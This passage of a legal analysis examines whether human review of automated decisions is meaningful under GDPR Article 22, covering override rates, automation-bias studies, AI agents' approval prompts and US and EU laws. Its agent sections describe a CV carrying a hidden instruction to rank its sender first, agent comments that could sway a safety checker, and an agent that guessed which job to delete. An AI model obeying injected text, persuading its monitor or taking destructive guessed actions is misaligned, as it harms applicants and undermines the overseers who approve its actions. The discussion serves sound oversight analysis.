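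In a regulator's investigation, the drivers do not have to produce the evidence. The authority must establish the breach before it can impose a fine, but it can order the company to hand over information. It can compare when the software flagged a driver with when the account went offline, and look for any human action in between. If nobody reviewed the decision, that would settle the case fairly easily. If two employees nominally approved it, the log would show their names and clicks, but the authority would still have to find out what they had read.

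A controller's public statements also have to match its defence. If its privacy notice announces automated decisions, as Uber's did, a later claim of human review contradicts the notice. If the notice describes a human review that doesn't take place, the controller has concealed an automated decision from the people it affects and may breach Article 13 as well as Article 22.

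## What human approvers do in practice

A regulator with access to a company's logs can at least count how often reviewers changed the software's result. In the public systems discussed here, this override rate is about 5% or less.

### How often officials change the result

The lowest rate comes from the Polish employment service, whose software sorted job seekers into three groups, or profiles, until 2019. The sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of all cases, a figure from a 2015 letter by the labour ministry. They don't state the period it covers, but the system started in May 2014, so it can't be much longer than a year and a half. Tarkowski's *Poland*, a survey of the country's automated systems, cites official data of less than 1%. Later research by the two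 sociologists put the share below 4%, so 0.58% may be too low for the system's whole lifetime.

Almost half the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once. Counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014, so one who changed 0.58% of profiles would change one or two in her entire caseload. The staff evidently knew they could change profiles but rarely thought it worth doing. Anyone who changed a profile had to type in a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it registered all such changes. Counsellors also had little time to form their own view, since the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes.

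The override rate understates how much these counsellors influenced the results, because they entered the answers to 16 of the software's 24 questions. One question was about what made it difficult for the person to find work, and homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers. One counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" if she thought the real problem was the lack of an address. Some counsellors made sure that homeless people, whatever their score, ended up in the third profile, which offered the least help. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes clerks who adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted, and many others who treated the computer's decision as final.

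Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi to help decide on matters such as temporary leave and parole. The tool estimates the risk that an inmate will reoffend or become violent. Staff normally interview each inmate every six months and enter 10 or 43 risk factors. The software rates the risk as low, medium or high, and one of about 100 "validators" settles the final rating. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, said the final rating matches the software's "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. He gave no period or number of cases, so the figure is only his estimate.

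Camps was describing the third version of RisCanvi, about eleven years after its introduction. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025) reports that the Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025. His figure may therefore no longer apply. The figure also leaves out inmates without a current assessment. Of the 7,302 prisoners involved in a violent incident between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time.

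A match of 95% is higher than one would expect from two independent assessors. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied RisCanvi, finds it about as accurate as human experts. Suppose an expert and a tool each get 75% of yes-or-no predictions right and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%, so they agree in about 62%. Validators and the software use the same risk factors, so their mistakes overlap and they agree more often. Even so, a 95% match suggests that many validators start from the software's rating instead of making their own.

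The Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will suffer more of it, and her protection depends on the result. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, found that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. elDiario.es reported that the interior ministry rejected the audit as lacking rigour because it rested on 31 interviews, while the police had made more than five million assessments since 2007. But Spanish officials also gave a figure of about 95% to the New York Times, whose investigation also appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

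Neither statement specifies the period it covers. If the rate applied to all five million assessments, officers would have changed about 250,000 of them, which is a substantial number. According to audit text reproduced in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the risk level less often when they feel overworked. Spain introduced VioGén 2 in 2025, so the 95% figure describes the earlier version.

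### Why a low override rate proves little by itself

*El Estado algorítmico* (2026), a legal study of VioGén and RisCanvi, concludes that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice. The 95% figures alone can't prove this, though it may be true.

Let *e* be the share of files in which the software's result is wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers detect and correct, and *f* the share of correct results that they wrongly change. Then:

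override rate = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

The first term covers good corrections and the second covers bad ones. After review, the share of files with a wrong result is *e*·(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)·*f*. The table shows three groups of reviewers who each handle 1,000 files and change ten results.

| Error share *e* | Detection rate *d* | False-correction rate *f* | Overrides | Wrong results after review |
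|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 1% | 100% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | About 1% | 10 | 20 |

The reviewers in all three rows have an override rate of 1%. Those in the first row miss nine errors out of ten, while those in the second find every one. Those in the third miss all ten errors and overturn ten correct results, so the people concerned would have been better off without a review.

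A high reversal rate doesn't prove careful review either, because a bank that wanted to look diligent could tell its clerks to reverse one refusal in 20, and they could pick the files at random. Figures on how often users approve AI agents' actions have the same problem.

The override rate does set an upper limit on *d*, because reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of results they change. If the Polish software put 5% of people in the wrong profile, counsellors who changed 0.58% of profiles corrected at most 12% of the errors. If VioGén's score was wrong in 20% of cases, officers who changed 5% corrected at most a quarter of the errors. A low override rate can therefore be good evidence of weak review if someone has an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong.

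That estimate is hard to get for a risk score. According to the interior ministry, about 14% of the women whom VioGén rated as low risk reported further harm. Some of those ratings were probably mistakes, but a low risk isn't zero, so a woman whose risk was rated correctly can still be harmed. The New York Times found that VioGén had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low in 55 of 98 homicides covered by a judicial review. To judge the officers, we would also need to know what information they had that the software had not taken into account.

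### What experiments find

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the advice themselves. They can then test for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows that it is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports automation bias among 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

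The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). If the flawed advice did no harm in the three cases without errors, it lowered the average score in the other three by about 28 points. The training was evidently not enough to protect these doctors, though they must have rejected some of the bad advice to score as well as they did.

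Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found something close to the opposite in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train software that predicted how well an applicant would do. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. A "fair" version left both out.

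In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks then chose which applicant to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from the fair software and 477 saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told participants which version they had and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had actually done.

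Participants followed both versions to the same small extent. Even when the software gave one applicant a plus overall and the other a minus, they chose the better-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the software. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote in a summary of the project that the human overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

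The software did shift participants' choices, so "ignored" is a little too strong. Participants who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair software showed no such bias, and those who used the generic software were biased against women, despite the warning. The fair software did not reduce bias by nationality.

In Gaudeul and colleagues' data, participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either version of the software as without any. This only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that participants followed the generic software more often when its preferences matched their own. The simpler reading is that people kept their biases and the software added its own.

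Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits one's stereotypes. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for it. Participants made a decision about teachers' contracts after receiving a prediction, attributed to either an algorithm or human experts, that conflicted with other information they were given. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the experts. The second, with 904, had the same result, but people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it was attributed to the algorithm or the experts.

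The third experiment is the most relevant here because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. It found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect the participants were wary because of a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) did find a related pattern among Dutch police officers, who followed a mock system's recommendations when these matched their professional judgement.

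Professionals barely follow a machine in an experiment but accept its results 95% or 99% of the time at work, probably mainly because the task is set up differently. Participants in the hiring and lending experiment chose between two people and could pick either with equal ease. A Polish counsellor, by contrast, received a finished profile and had to justify any change in writing. She may have accepted the profile without trusting the software. An official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) found that 44% of job-centre staff considered it useless for their everyday work.

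*How Context Matters*, a study of the same Polish system, points out that earlier research focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. If those conditions explain much of the deference, a controller can change the override rate without changing anyone's opinion of the software, for example by requiring a written reason for confirming a refusal as well as for reversing it. Green (2022) is more pessimistic, arguing in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people can't do what oversight rules expect of them.

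### When reviewers catch errors

The best field evidence against that pessimism comes from a child-welfare hotline in the United States, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) also found that racial and socioeconomic disparities in the resulting decisions were substantially smaller than the algorithm alone would have produced.

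Unlike a clerk who sees only a score and a button, these workers knew what the caller had reported, so they could notice when a score seemed wrong for that family. Their job was also to decide about each report, not to release a result that somebody was already waiting for.

It may also help to form an opinion before seeing the algorithm's prediction. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, asked people to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison for a new crime. The participants were members of the public and students or professionals in relevant fields, including RisCanvi users. Every group became more accurate when they revised their predictions with the help of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, and the professionals did better overall.

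RisCanvi has at least one known weakness that validators could correct. According to Euronews (2024), an audit by the data firm Dribia, *Informe Tiresias* (2024), found no "serious discriminatory biases", but the algorithm failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. A validator who knows about the violence can raise the rating. The Catalan authorities could check whether validators do so by comparing the algorithm's ratings with the validators' for this group, which would be more informative than the overall 95% figure.

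### How to measure real review

Suppose a bank's clerks change ten of 1,000 refusals. The bank has four practical ways to find out whether the clerks caught 10% of the errors or all of them.

The bank can plant errors, as the EDPS recommends. If it adds 20 invented applications that the software has wrongly refused, clerks of the first kind will catch about two and clerks of the second kind all 20. This measures *d* directly. To measure *f*, the bank also has to add files that the software has correctly refused. At ten minutes a file, 20 planted errors take each clerk more than three hours, and the result is still rough. If a clerk catches 18, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Invented errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and if real errors are rare, planting many more may make the clerks more watchful than usual.

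The bank can also have clerks record their own decision before they see the software's. Say a clerk disagrees with the software on 12 of 100 files at first, and on only one after seeing its result. Somebody then has to examine the 11 files on which she changed her mind to find out whether she was right to do so. The method takes about 17 hours per 100 files, so it suits an occasional test better than everyday use. A clerk in a hurry may also start to enter the result she expects from the software instead of her own decision.

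In a blind re-review, a second person decides a random sample of the confirmed refusals again without seeing the score or the first clerk's decision. The clerks left 990 refusals unchanged. If they caught only 10% of the errors, 90 of those refusals are wrong, and a sample of 100 will contain about nine of them. If they caught every error, the sample will contain none. If the second person finds no errors in the sample, the share of wrong refusals among the rest is probably below 3%.

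Blind re-review seems the best of the four for the effort involved, because 17 hours of work is enough to tell these two cases apart and the bank can reopen the wrong refusals it finds. Its main weakness is that the second reviewer can be wrong too. She also won't know about anything missing from the file, such as the applicant's new job, and two reasonable people may disagree about a borderline loan without either being wrong.

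Time per file is the easiest measure to collect, since the bank's system probably records it already. Very short times, like those reported at Cigna, can rule out a real review. When the times are longer, comparing files is more informative. A clerk who spends 40 seconds on both a one-page application and a self-employed applicant's three years of accounts is probably not reading the accounts. The measure becomes less useful once the bank sets a minimum time, because clerks can meet it by leaving the file open while they answer e-mail.

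## AI agents that ask for a confirming click

An AI agent breaks a task into steps and carries them out with tools such as a search engine, a company database or an e-mail account. Many agents pause to ask a person to approve what comes next. An organisation that uses an agent to decide about people may want to treat this confirmation as the human involvement that keeps the decision outside Article 22.

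### What happens before the click

*Agentic artificial intelligence*, a February 2026 guide to agents from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), uses a business trip as its example. The agent finds a trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, and checks exchange rates, transport routes, the weather and the news. It then selects and pays for a hotel and tickets, and sends the employee the documents.

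Suppose this agent pauses before it buys anything. The employee sees one hotel, one train, a total price and a "confirm" button. He doesn't see the 11 hotels the agent dropped, or that it dropped the best one because it misread the cancellation terms. He also doesn't see what the agent has already sent out. The AEPD points out that each call to an outside service is itself an output that may contain personal data and that the user and the controller may never notice.

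Developers, employers and users can all influence when an agent stops to ask for approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI company's coding agent originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the UK regulator's report on agents, describes an agent that makes purchases up to a set amount and needs permission to spend more.

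Even a short, clear confirmation request can leave out what the approver most needs to know. In an incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approver would have seen a command to delete one particular job. She would have had to look up the job to find out that the agent had guessed and that the job might belong to a colleague.

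The agent often writes the explanation that accompanies its request for approval. When Anthropic built software to check its agent's actions, it removed the agent's comments from what the checker reads, because persuasive comments could lead the checker to approve a bad action. A human approver usually sees the agent's comments and may see little else.

### When Article 22 applies to an agent's action

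Most confirmation clicks fall outside Article 22. When a woman approves a train ticket her agent is buying for her, or a programmer lets an agent edit a file of code, no controller is making a decision about a data subject. The AEPD also notes that an organisation can use an agent without making any Article 22 decision, and gives the example of an agent that summarises events and sends the summaries to employees according to their declared interests.

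Article 22 is relevant when a controller uses an agent for a decision that seriously affects someone. The ICO mentions a lettings company whose agent assesses whether a prospective tenant is reliable, perhaps using incorrect information. A recruiter, a lender or a benefits office could use an agent in the same way.

The person who clicks must also act for the controller. If a lender's agent refuses a loan and asks the applicant to click "I accept", her click does not make the refusal a human decision. I know of no ruling on this, but it follows from the regulators' criteria, because they require a reviewer with authority to change the controller's result and the applicant has none.

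One transaction can also involve two decisions. For example, a consumer's agent finds a washing machine, she clicks "buy in instalments", and the shop's software turns her down. The refusal is the shop's decision, and Article 22 may apply to it even though she approved the purchase.

### One click for 400 applicants

An employer receives 400 applications for a job. Its agent reads them, looks up missing details, ranks the applicants and shows the recruiter a list under the question "Invite these 20 to interview?" She clicks "confirm", and the agent sends 20 invitations and refuses the other 380 applicants, whose applications no person has opened.

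The question on the screen covered only the invitations. The refusals, which are the decisions applicants have reason to complain about, went out without being shown there.

Two of the three conditions for Article 22 are easy to meet here. Each refusal ends an applicant's chance of getting the job, which fits the CJEU's broad reading of "decision", and recital 71 gives online recruitment as an example of a significant effect. The dispute will be about the word "solely". The recruiter did not consider whether any of the 380 applicants deserved an interview. The employer can say that she still decided, because the agent could not have sent any letters without her, but this shows only that she could have stopped the whole batch.

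*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an analysis of human roles in AI systems, distinguishes people who are part of the process that produces a decision from people who can only correct its result. It places someone who confirms an otherwise autonomous process in the corrective group, which fits the recruiter well. But the distinction doesn't settle the legal question, because a recruiter who read all 400 files after receiving the ranking would also be in the corrective group, and regulators would accept her review as meaningful.

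Article 22 could also apply under the SCHUFA ruling, because the ranking may itself be the decision if the recruiter draws strongly on it. This is an inference, since the CJEU ruled on a score from an outside agency, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* treats the legal status of rankings as a separate question of interpretation. The Austrian ruling on job seekers supports the inference because that case involved no outside agency.

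A ranking also needs a different measure of reliance. The evidence in SCHUFA was the refusal rate among low scorers, but with 20 places for 400 people, that rate shows almost nothing about whether the recruiter relied on the agent. If she ignored the agent and picked 20 people at random, she would still refuse about 361 of the 380 people ranked below the top 20, or 95%.

The overlap between the agent's 20 names and the recruiter's 20 is more informative. About one name would match if she picked hers at random, while all 20 match if she clicks "confirm". A careful recruiter might agree with the agent on many strong candidates, but if the lists are identical in one hiring round after another, the agent's ranking is very probably deciding the outcome.

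Under the regulators' criteria, the single click does not count as meaningful human involvement in the 380 rejections. The ICO expects involvement for each candidate, so reading only the 20 proposed applications before confirming would not be enough. If the recruiter replaced three of them with the applicants ranked 21 to 23, she would have read 23 applications, and the employer would still reject 377 people whose applications nobody had read.

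The AEPD's criteria for assessing human intervention in an agent's decisions include two points missing from the 2018 EU guidelines. The reviewer should have enough time for each decision, and the controller should check whether anyone is pressuring her not to disagree. At three minutes each, the 380 applications would take 19 hours. The reviewer should also have information the software did not take into account.

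Under the UK's statutory definition, a British employer would have to argue that one click was meaningful human involvement in the decisions about 380 people whose applications nobody had opened.

### A recruiter who reads the files first

The employer could instead hide the ranking until the recruiter has read all 400 applications and recorded her own choices. Suppose she picks 25 people, 12 of whom are also among the agent's 20. She rereads the applications of the eight people only the agent chose and the 13 only she chose. She finds that she overlooked relevant experience in one application and that the agent failed to recognise a foreign degree in another. She then chooses 20 people to invite.

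The agent influenced the result, but a person considered every applicant and could have decided differently on each, so the refusals should fall outside Article 22. The list she made before seeing the ranking also lets the employer prove more than a click would.

She doesn't have to read the files first to satisfy the ICO. In one of its examples, a recruiter sees the scores, goes through every candidate's profile and answers, can consult the CVs, and then decides. The ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement. Reading first protects better against automation bias, and is useful mainly to an employer that expects a challenge to its process.

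The design fails if the recruiter reads only the agent's summaries. An agent that condenses each application into five lines may leave out that an applicant led a team for four years. The recruiter would then consider all 400 people carefully, but only on facts the agent had selected. She needs the original applications, and the employer needs some evidence that she opens them.

Reading 400 files for three minutes each takes 20 hours, which removes much of the reason for using an agent. The ICO reports in *Key findings how are employers automating their recruitment processes* that this tension between efficiency and human involvement was most noticeable when employers rejected people. An employer can lawfully spend less time by accepting that the refusals are automated and offering applicants the safeguards. An employer in the EU, unlike one in the UK, also needs one of the three exceptions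 to do this, so it has more to gain from claiming that the click was a human decision.

### Several agents, one click

The employer's "agent" may be several agents. One collects the applications and looks up missing details, another checks qualifications, a third ranks the applicants and a fourth writes the letters. Suppose the second agent wrongly records that Maria has no forklift licence. The third ranks her 390th for that reason, and the recruiter sees a list of 20 names that doesn't include hers.

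It is unclear which of these steps is the decision about Maria. SCHUFA suggests that it is the output that settles the result in practice. For most of the 380 that is the ranking, but for Maria it is the qualification check, because no later step was likely to change her result. If the second agent removed everyone without a licence from the list, each removal would look even more like a decision. The ICO acknowledges that some employers filter applications by specific criteria they set in advance. A person may well have chosen the licence requirement, but no person checked whether Maria met it.

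In its February report on AI, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the Dutch authority Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that interactions between agents in such systems can produce outcomes nobody intended, so an organisation has to control the system as a whole as well as each part. It also recommends restricting an agent to one specific task, which makes monitoring easier. In Maria's case, a separate qualification check with its own log would help the employer find the error, but only if someone had a reason to look.

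An approval can also end up covering more than the person agreed to as it passes from one agent to the next. Anthropic found that when its main agent gives work to a second agent, the second receives the instruction as if the user had written it, so every task looks authorised. The company therefore checks the work both when the main agent hands it over and when the result comes back. Without a similar check, the recruiter's click on 20 names could reach the letter-writing agent as an instruction to refuse 380 people. The log would then show that she had approved refusals that never appeared on her screen.

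### Who is responsible for the agent

The authorities agree that an organisation cannot shift responsibility to an agent it uses. The ICO states that agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets the AEPD's guide the same way.

The AEPD suggests allocating responsibility among the companies involved by imagining the same work without an agent. An employer that hired an outside firm to sort job applications on its instructions would be the controller, and the firm would be its processor, meaning a company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf. Replacing the firm's staff with software doesn't change those roles. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a provider that runs an agent for a business customer should document which role it has, which requires a legal analysis.

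The ICO lists among the new risks of agents that it can be hard to tell controllers from processors along the supply chain. The employer may also not know where its information came from. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that data protection impact assessments are supposed to identify risks before an organisation deploys a system, but that it is hard to specify in advance which data an agent will process and why. If an agent chooses its own sources, the recruiter may be unable to consider all the relevant data because nobody has a list of those sources.

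### Whether a supplier can be in SCHUFA's position

Few suppliers of agents closely resemble SCHUFA, which was the controller of its own scoring. The table compares four suppliers the employer might use with SCHUFA. The roles in the second column follow from the GDPR's definitions and the AEPD's guide, but the third column is inference, because the CJEU did not have to consider a supplier that acts on its customer's instructions.

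| Supplier | Likely role | In SCHUFA's position? |
|---|---|---|
| A website that gives the agent general information, such as a list of recognised degrees, and learns nothing about any applicant | None under data protection law | No |
| A company whose language model processes the applications only on the employer's instructions | Processor | Probably not |
| A hiring platform that ranks applicants by criteria and weights the employer has chosen | Usually processor | Probably not |
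| A hiring platform that keeps its own profiles of applicants and sells "fit" scores to many employers | Controller of the profiles and scores | Probably, if employers draw strongly on the scores |

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a supplier acting as a processor counts as a controller for any processing whose purposes and means it starts to determine. An example would be a platform that uses one employer's applications to build profiles it sells to others. Using the applications to retrain a language model could also make the supplier a controller, but only for the retraining, and would not make it responsible for Maria's refusal.

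If the supplier is only a processor, part of the gap that worried the Court in SCHUFA returns. Maria can demand an explanation from the employer, which may not know why the model ranked her 390th. The employer is better placed than OQ's lender in one respect, because it can choose its supplier and use the contract to secure access to the necessary information. The ICO also expects suppliers to make sure their systems suit their customers and the tasks the systems will perform. But a small employer buying a standard product may have little power to negotiate, and the law still holds it responsible.

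### How often users approve

The best figures on confirmation clicks come from Anthropic and concern coding. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%.

Such a high approval rate doesn't prove that users click without reading, for the same reason that a low override rate doesn't. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a careful programmer would approve them too. Users reject more often when the agent presents a plan for a whole task, turning down 39% of plans. Plans may be easier to judge than technical commands, but people may also disagree about them more often, so the difference doesn't reliably measure attention.

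Many users skip the confirmation requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets this as trust building gradually, but adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may simply have been setting the product up the way they liked.

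The post that gives the 97% figure also describes an experiment that tested more directly whether people notice a bad request. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were taking part in a study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests.

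Anthropic also tested "auto mode", software that checks an agent's actions in place of the user, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The human testers stopped only six commands that the software had let through. Using both checks on every command would have blocked 943, raising the rate from 89% to just under 90%.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, with no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it wants agents to run for longer without interruption. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. There seem to be no independent counts of how often users approve agents' requests. Anthropic commissioned outside companies to test auto mode, but they attacked the software and did not study human approvers.

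It is uncertain how far these results apply to a recruiter. A programmer has a reason to read a destructive command before approving it, because she may lose her own work, while a recruiter who approves a wrong refusal won't notice any loss to herself. The dangerous commands in the experiment were also visible on the screen, whereas Maria's missing licence was not. Both differences suggest that the recruiter would catch fewer errors than the testers did. But she may be less tired of clicking, because she makes one important decision where a programmer may face hundreds of small ones in a day.

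### Fewer confirmation steps, in better places

If people pay less attention with each request, an agent that asks about everything will get worse answers to the important questions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper on responsibility for agents, argues that multi-agent systems make so many decisions in succession that reviewing each one would slow the technology "to a crawl". The ICO worries that the number of steps could reduce the opportunity for meaningful human intervention.

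*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes to match oversight to the stakes. People would set the objectives and review overall results for routine actions, watch for exceptions in a second group of actions, and approve individual decisions only above a certain value or that involve vulnerable people. But people rubber-stamp decisions when they have too many to approve, become less vigilant when they watch for exceptions, and discover harm to an individual late when they review only overall results.

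The AEPD is more specific about when an agent should stop. It suggests requiring approval for high-impact actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as making a payment, sending a message or permanently deleting data. It also suggests stopping an agent that behaves unusually, for instance by opening a database outside its task. Users could add their own limits.

The AEPD also adopts a "rule of 2" from computer security. Without human supervision, an agent should not combine three things: processing material from uncontrolled sources, access to sensitive information, and the ability to act automatically. The employer's recruitment agent combines all three, since it reads documents from 400 strangers, handles their personal data and sends letters. An applicant could hide a sentence in his CV instructing the agent to rank him first. The rule therefore calls for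 human supervision before the letters go out, but if the supervisor only clicks "confirm", she will invite him. If she reads the 20 proposed files, she may well notice that he is unqualified, but she won't know that he pushed a better applicant down to 21st place.

One good time to ask for the recruiter's approval would be before the agent starts, on its plan for ranking the applicants. The recruiter might notice that the plan marks people down for gaps in their employment. Correcting that would take a few minutes and improve the treatment of all 400 applicants. However, approving or correcting the plan would not count as human involvement in the refusals, just as configuring a scoring model does not.

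A software checker has the same legal limitation. If the employer replaced the recruiter's click with something like auto mode, it might send fewer wrong refusals, but it could no longer argue that a person took part in the decision. Anthropic does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

Article 22 therefore limits how many confirmation steps an employer can remove. For purchases or code, a few good ones may be enough, but an employer that relies on human review of the refusals can't combine 380 reviews into one click. It can still remove all the other requests. If the agent looks up five facts about each applicant and asks permission each time, the recruiter has to click 2,000 times before she reaches the first decision. At five seconds a click, that takes nearly three hours, enough time to read 55 applications.

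## Other ways to write the rule

Article 22 leaves room for nominal approval because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Other laws on automated decisions use different triggers. A useful way to compare them is to ask whether a system falls outside the law if an organisation adds a clerk who confirms whatever the software proposes.

### New York City: how much the score weighs

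New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or classifies candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law applies if the employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions.

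The city's implementing rules narrow the phrase, although the word "assist" suggests that adding a person would make no difference. The rules cover an employer that relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. A recruiter who clicks "reject" for every low scorer relies on the score alone, so the rules still cover her employer.

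An employer can avoid the law by changing the weights. Suppose it combines a test score, a rating of the CV and an interview. If the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, the law applies. If each counts for a third, it doesn't, although the score will still settle many close cases.

Employers assess for themselves whether the law covers them, and they don't have to publish the assessment. In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether the 373 employers without a published audit broke the law, used no such tool, or decided that their tool didn't influence decisions enough to be covered.

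In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had received two complaints about these tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city's low count is therefore a poor measure of how many employers comply.

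### California: a binding definition of human involvement

California's privacy agency has adopted regulations on automated decision-making technology, and businesses must follow them from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to significant decisions on matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business that uses the technology must give notice beforehand, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

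The regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Under the regulations' definition of human involvement, a person must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

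A clerk who sees only a score and a "confirm" button fails this test, so the business must still provide the notice and the opt-out. The test resembles the European guidelines of 2018, but California includes it in the regulation itself. Like those guidelines, it doesn't mention time, so a lender could argue that a clerk with 43 seconds per file passes.

An earlier California draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for instance by producing output that a person uses as a key factor. The agency removed this provision in 2025 after businesses objected that the rules were too broad. Under the draft, a system would often have been covered even if a person carefully reviewed its output, so an employer would have gained little by pretending that someone did.

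The state's civil rights regulations for employers still take the broader approach. Since October 2025, they have expressly applied anti-discrimination law to computational processes that make an employment decision or facilitate a human one, whether a person rubber-stamps the output or reviews it thoroughly.

### Colorado: whether the output influences the decision

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI act covering systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. That term covered output that assisted in making a decision and could alter the result. The state delayed the act's start date, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that applies from 1 January 2027.

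The new law covers technology whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision. A bank clerk who confirms every refusal doesn't reduce the score's influence, so the law still applies to the bank. Examining each file reduces that influence somewhat, but a score that the clerk regularly takes into account may still be a material influence. To fall outside the law, the bank would have to show that the score hardly matters, and it would be hard to explain why it pays for a score with so little effect.

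This is close to the CJEU's concern with lenders that "draw strongly" on a score, and it has the same problem of proof. But the Colorado test is easier to satisfy, because an influence can be material without being decisive.

### Platform work: a human decision as a duty

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who work through platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, and many of its rights extend to the self-employed. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law. Its rules on automated decision-making apply to systems that "take or support" decisions with significant effects on these people, for example on their pay, assignments or accounts.

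Because the rule covers systems that "support" decisions, a platform that adds a reviewer must still explain the system to its workers and evaluate its effects at least every two years. The people who oversee the system need the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. The employment advisers in Poland whose managers discouraged changes had no such protection.

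For the most serious decisions, the directive requires more than oversight. A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. A platform therefore has to involve a person to comply with the directive, whereas it can avoid the rule in Article 22 by involving one.

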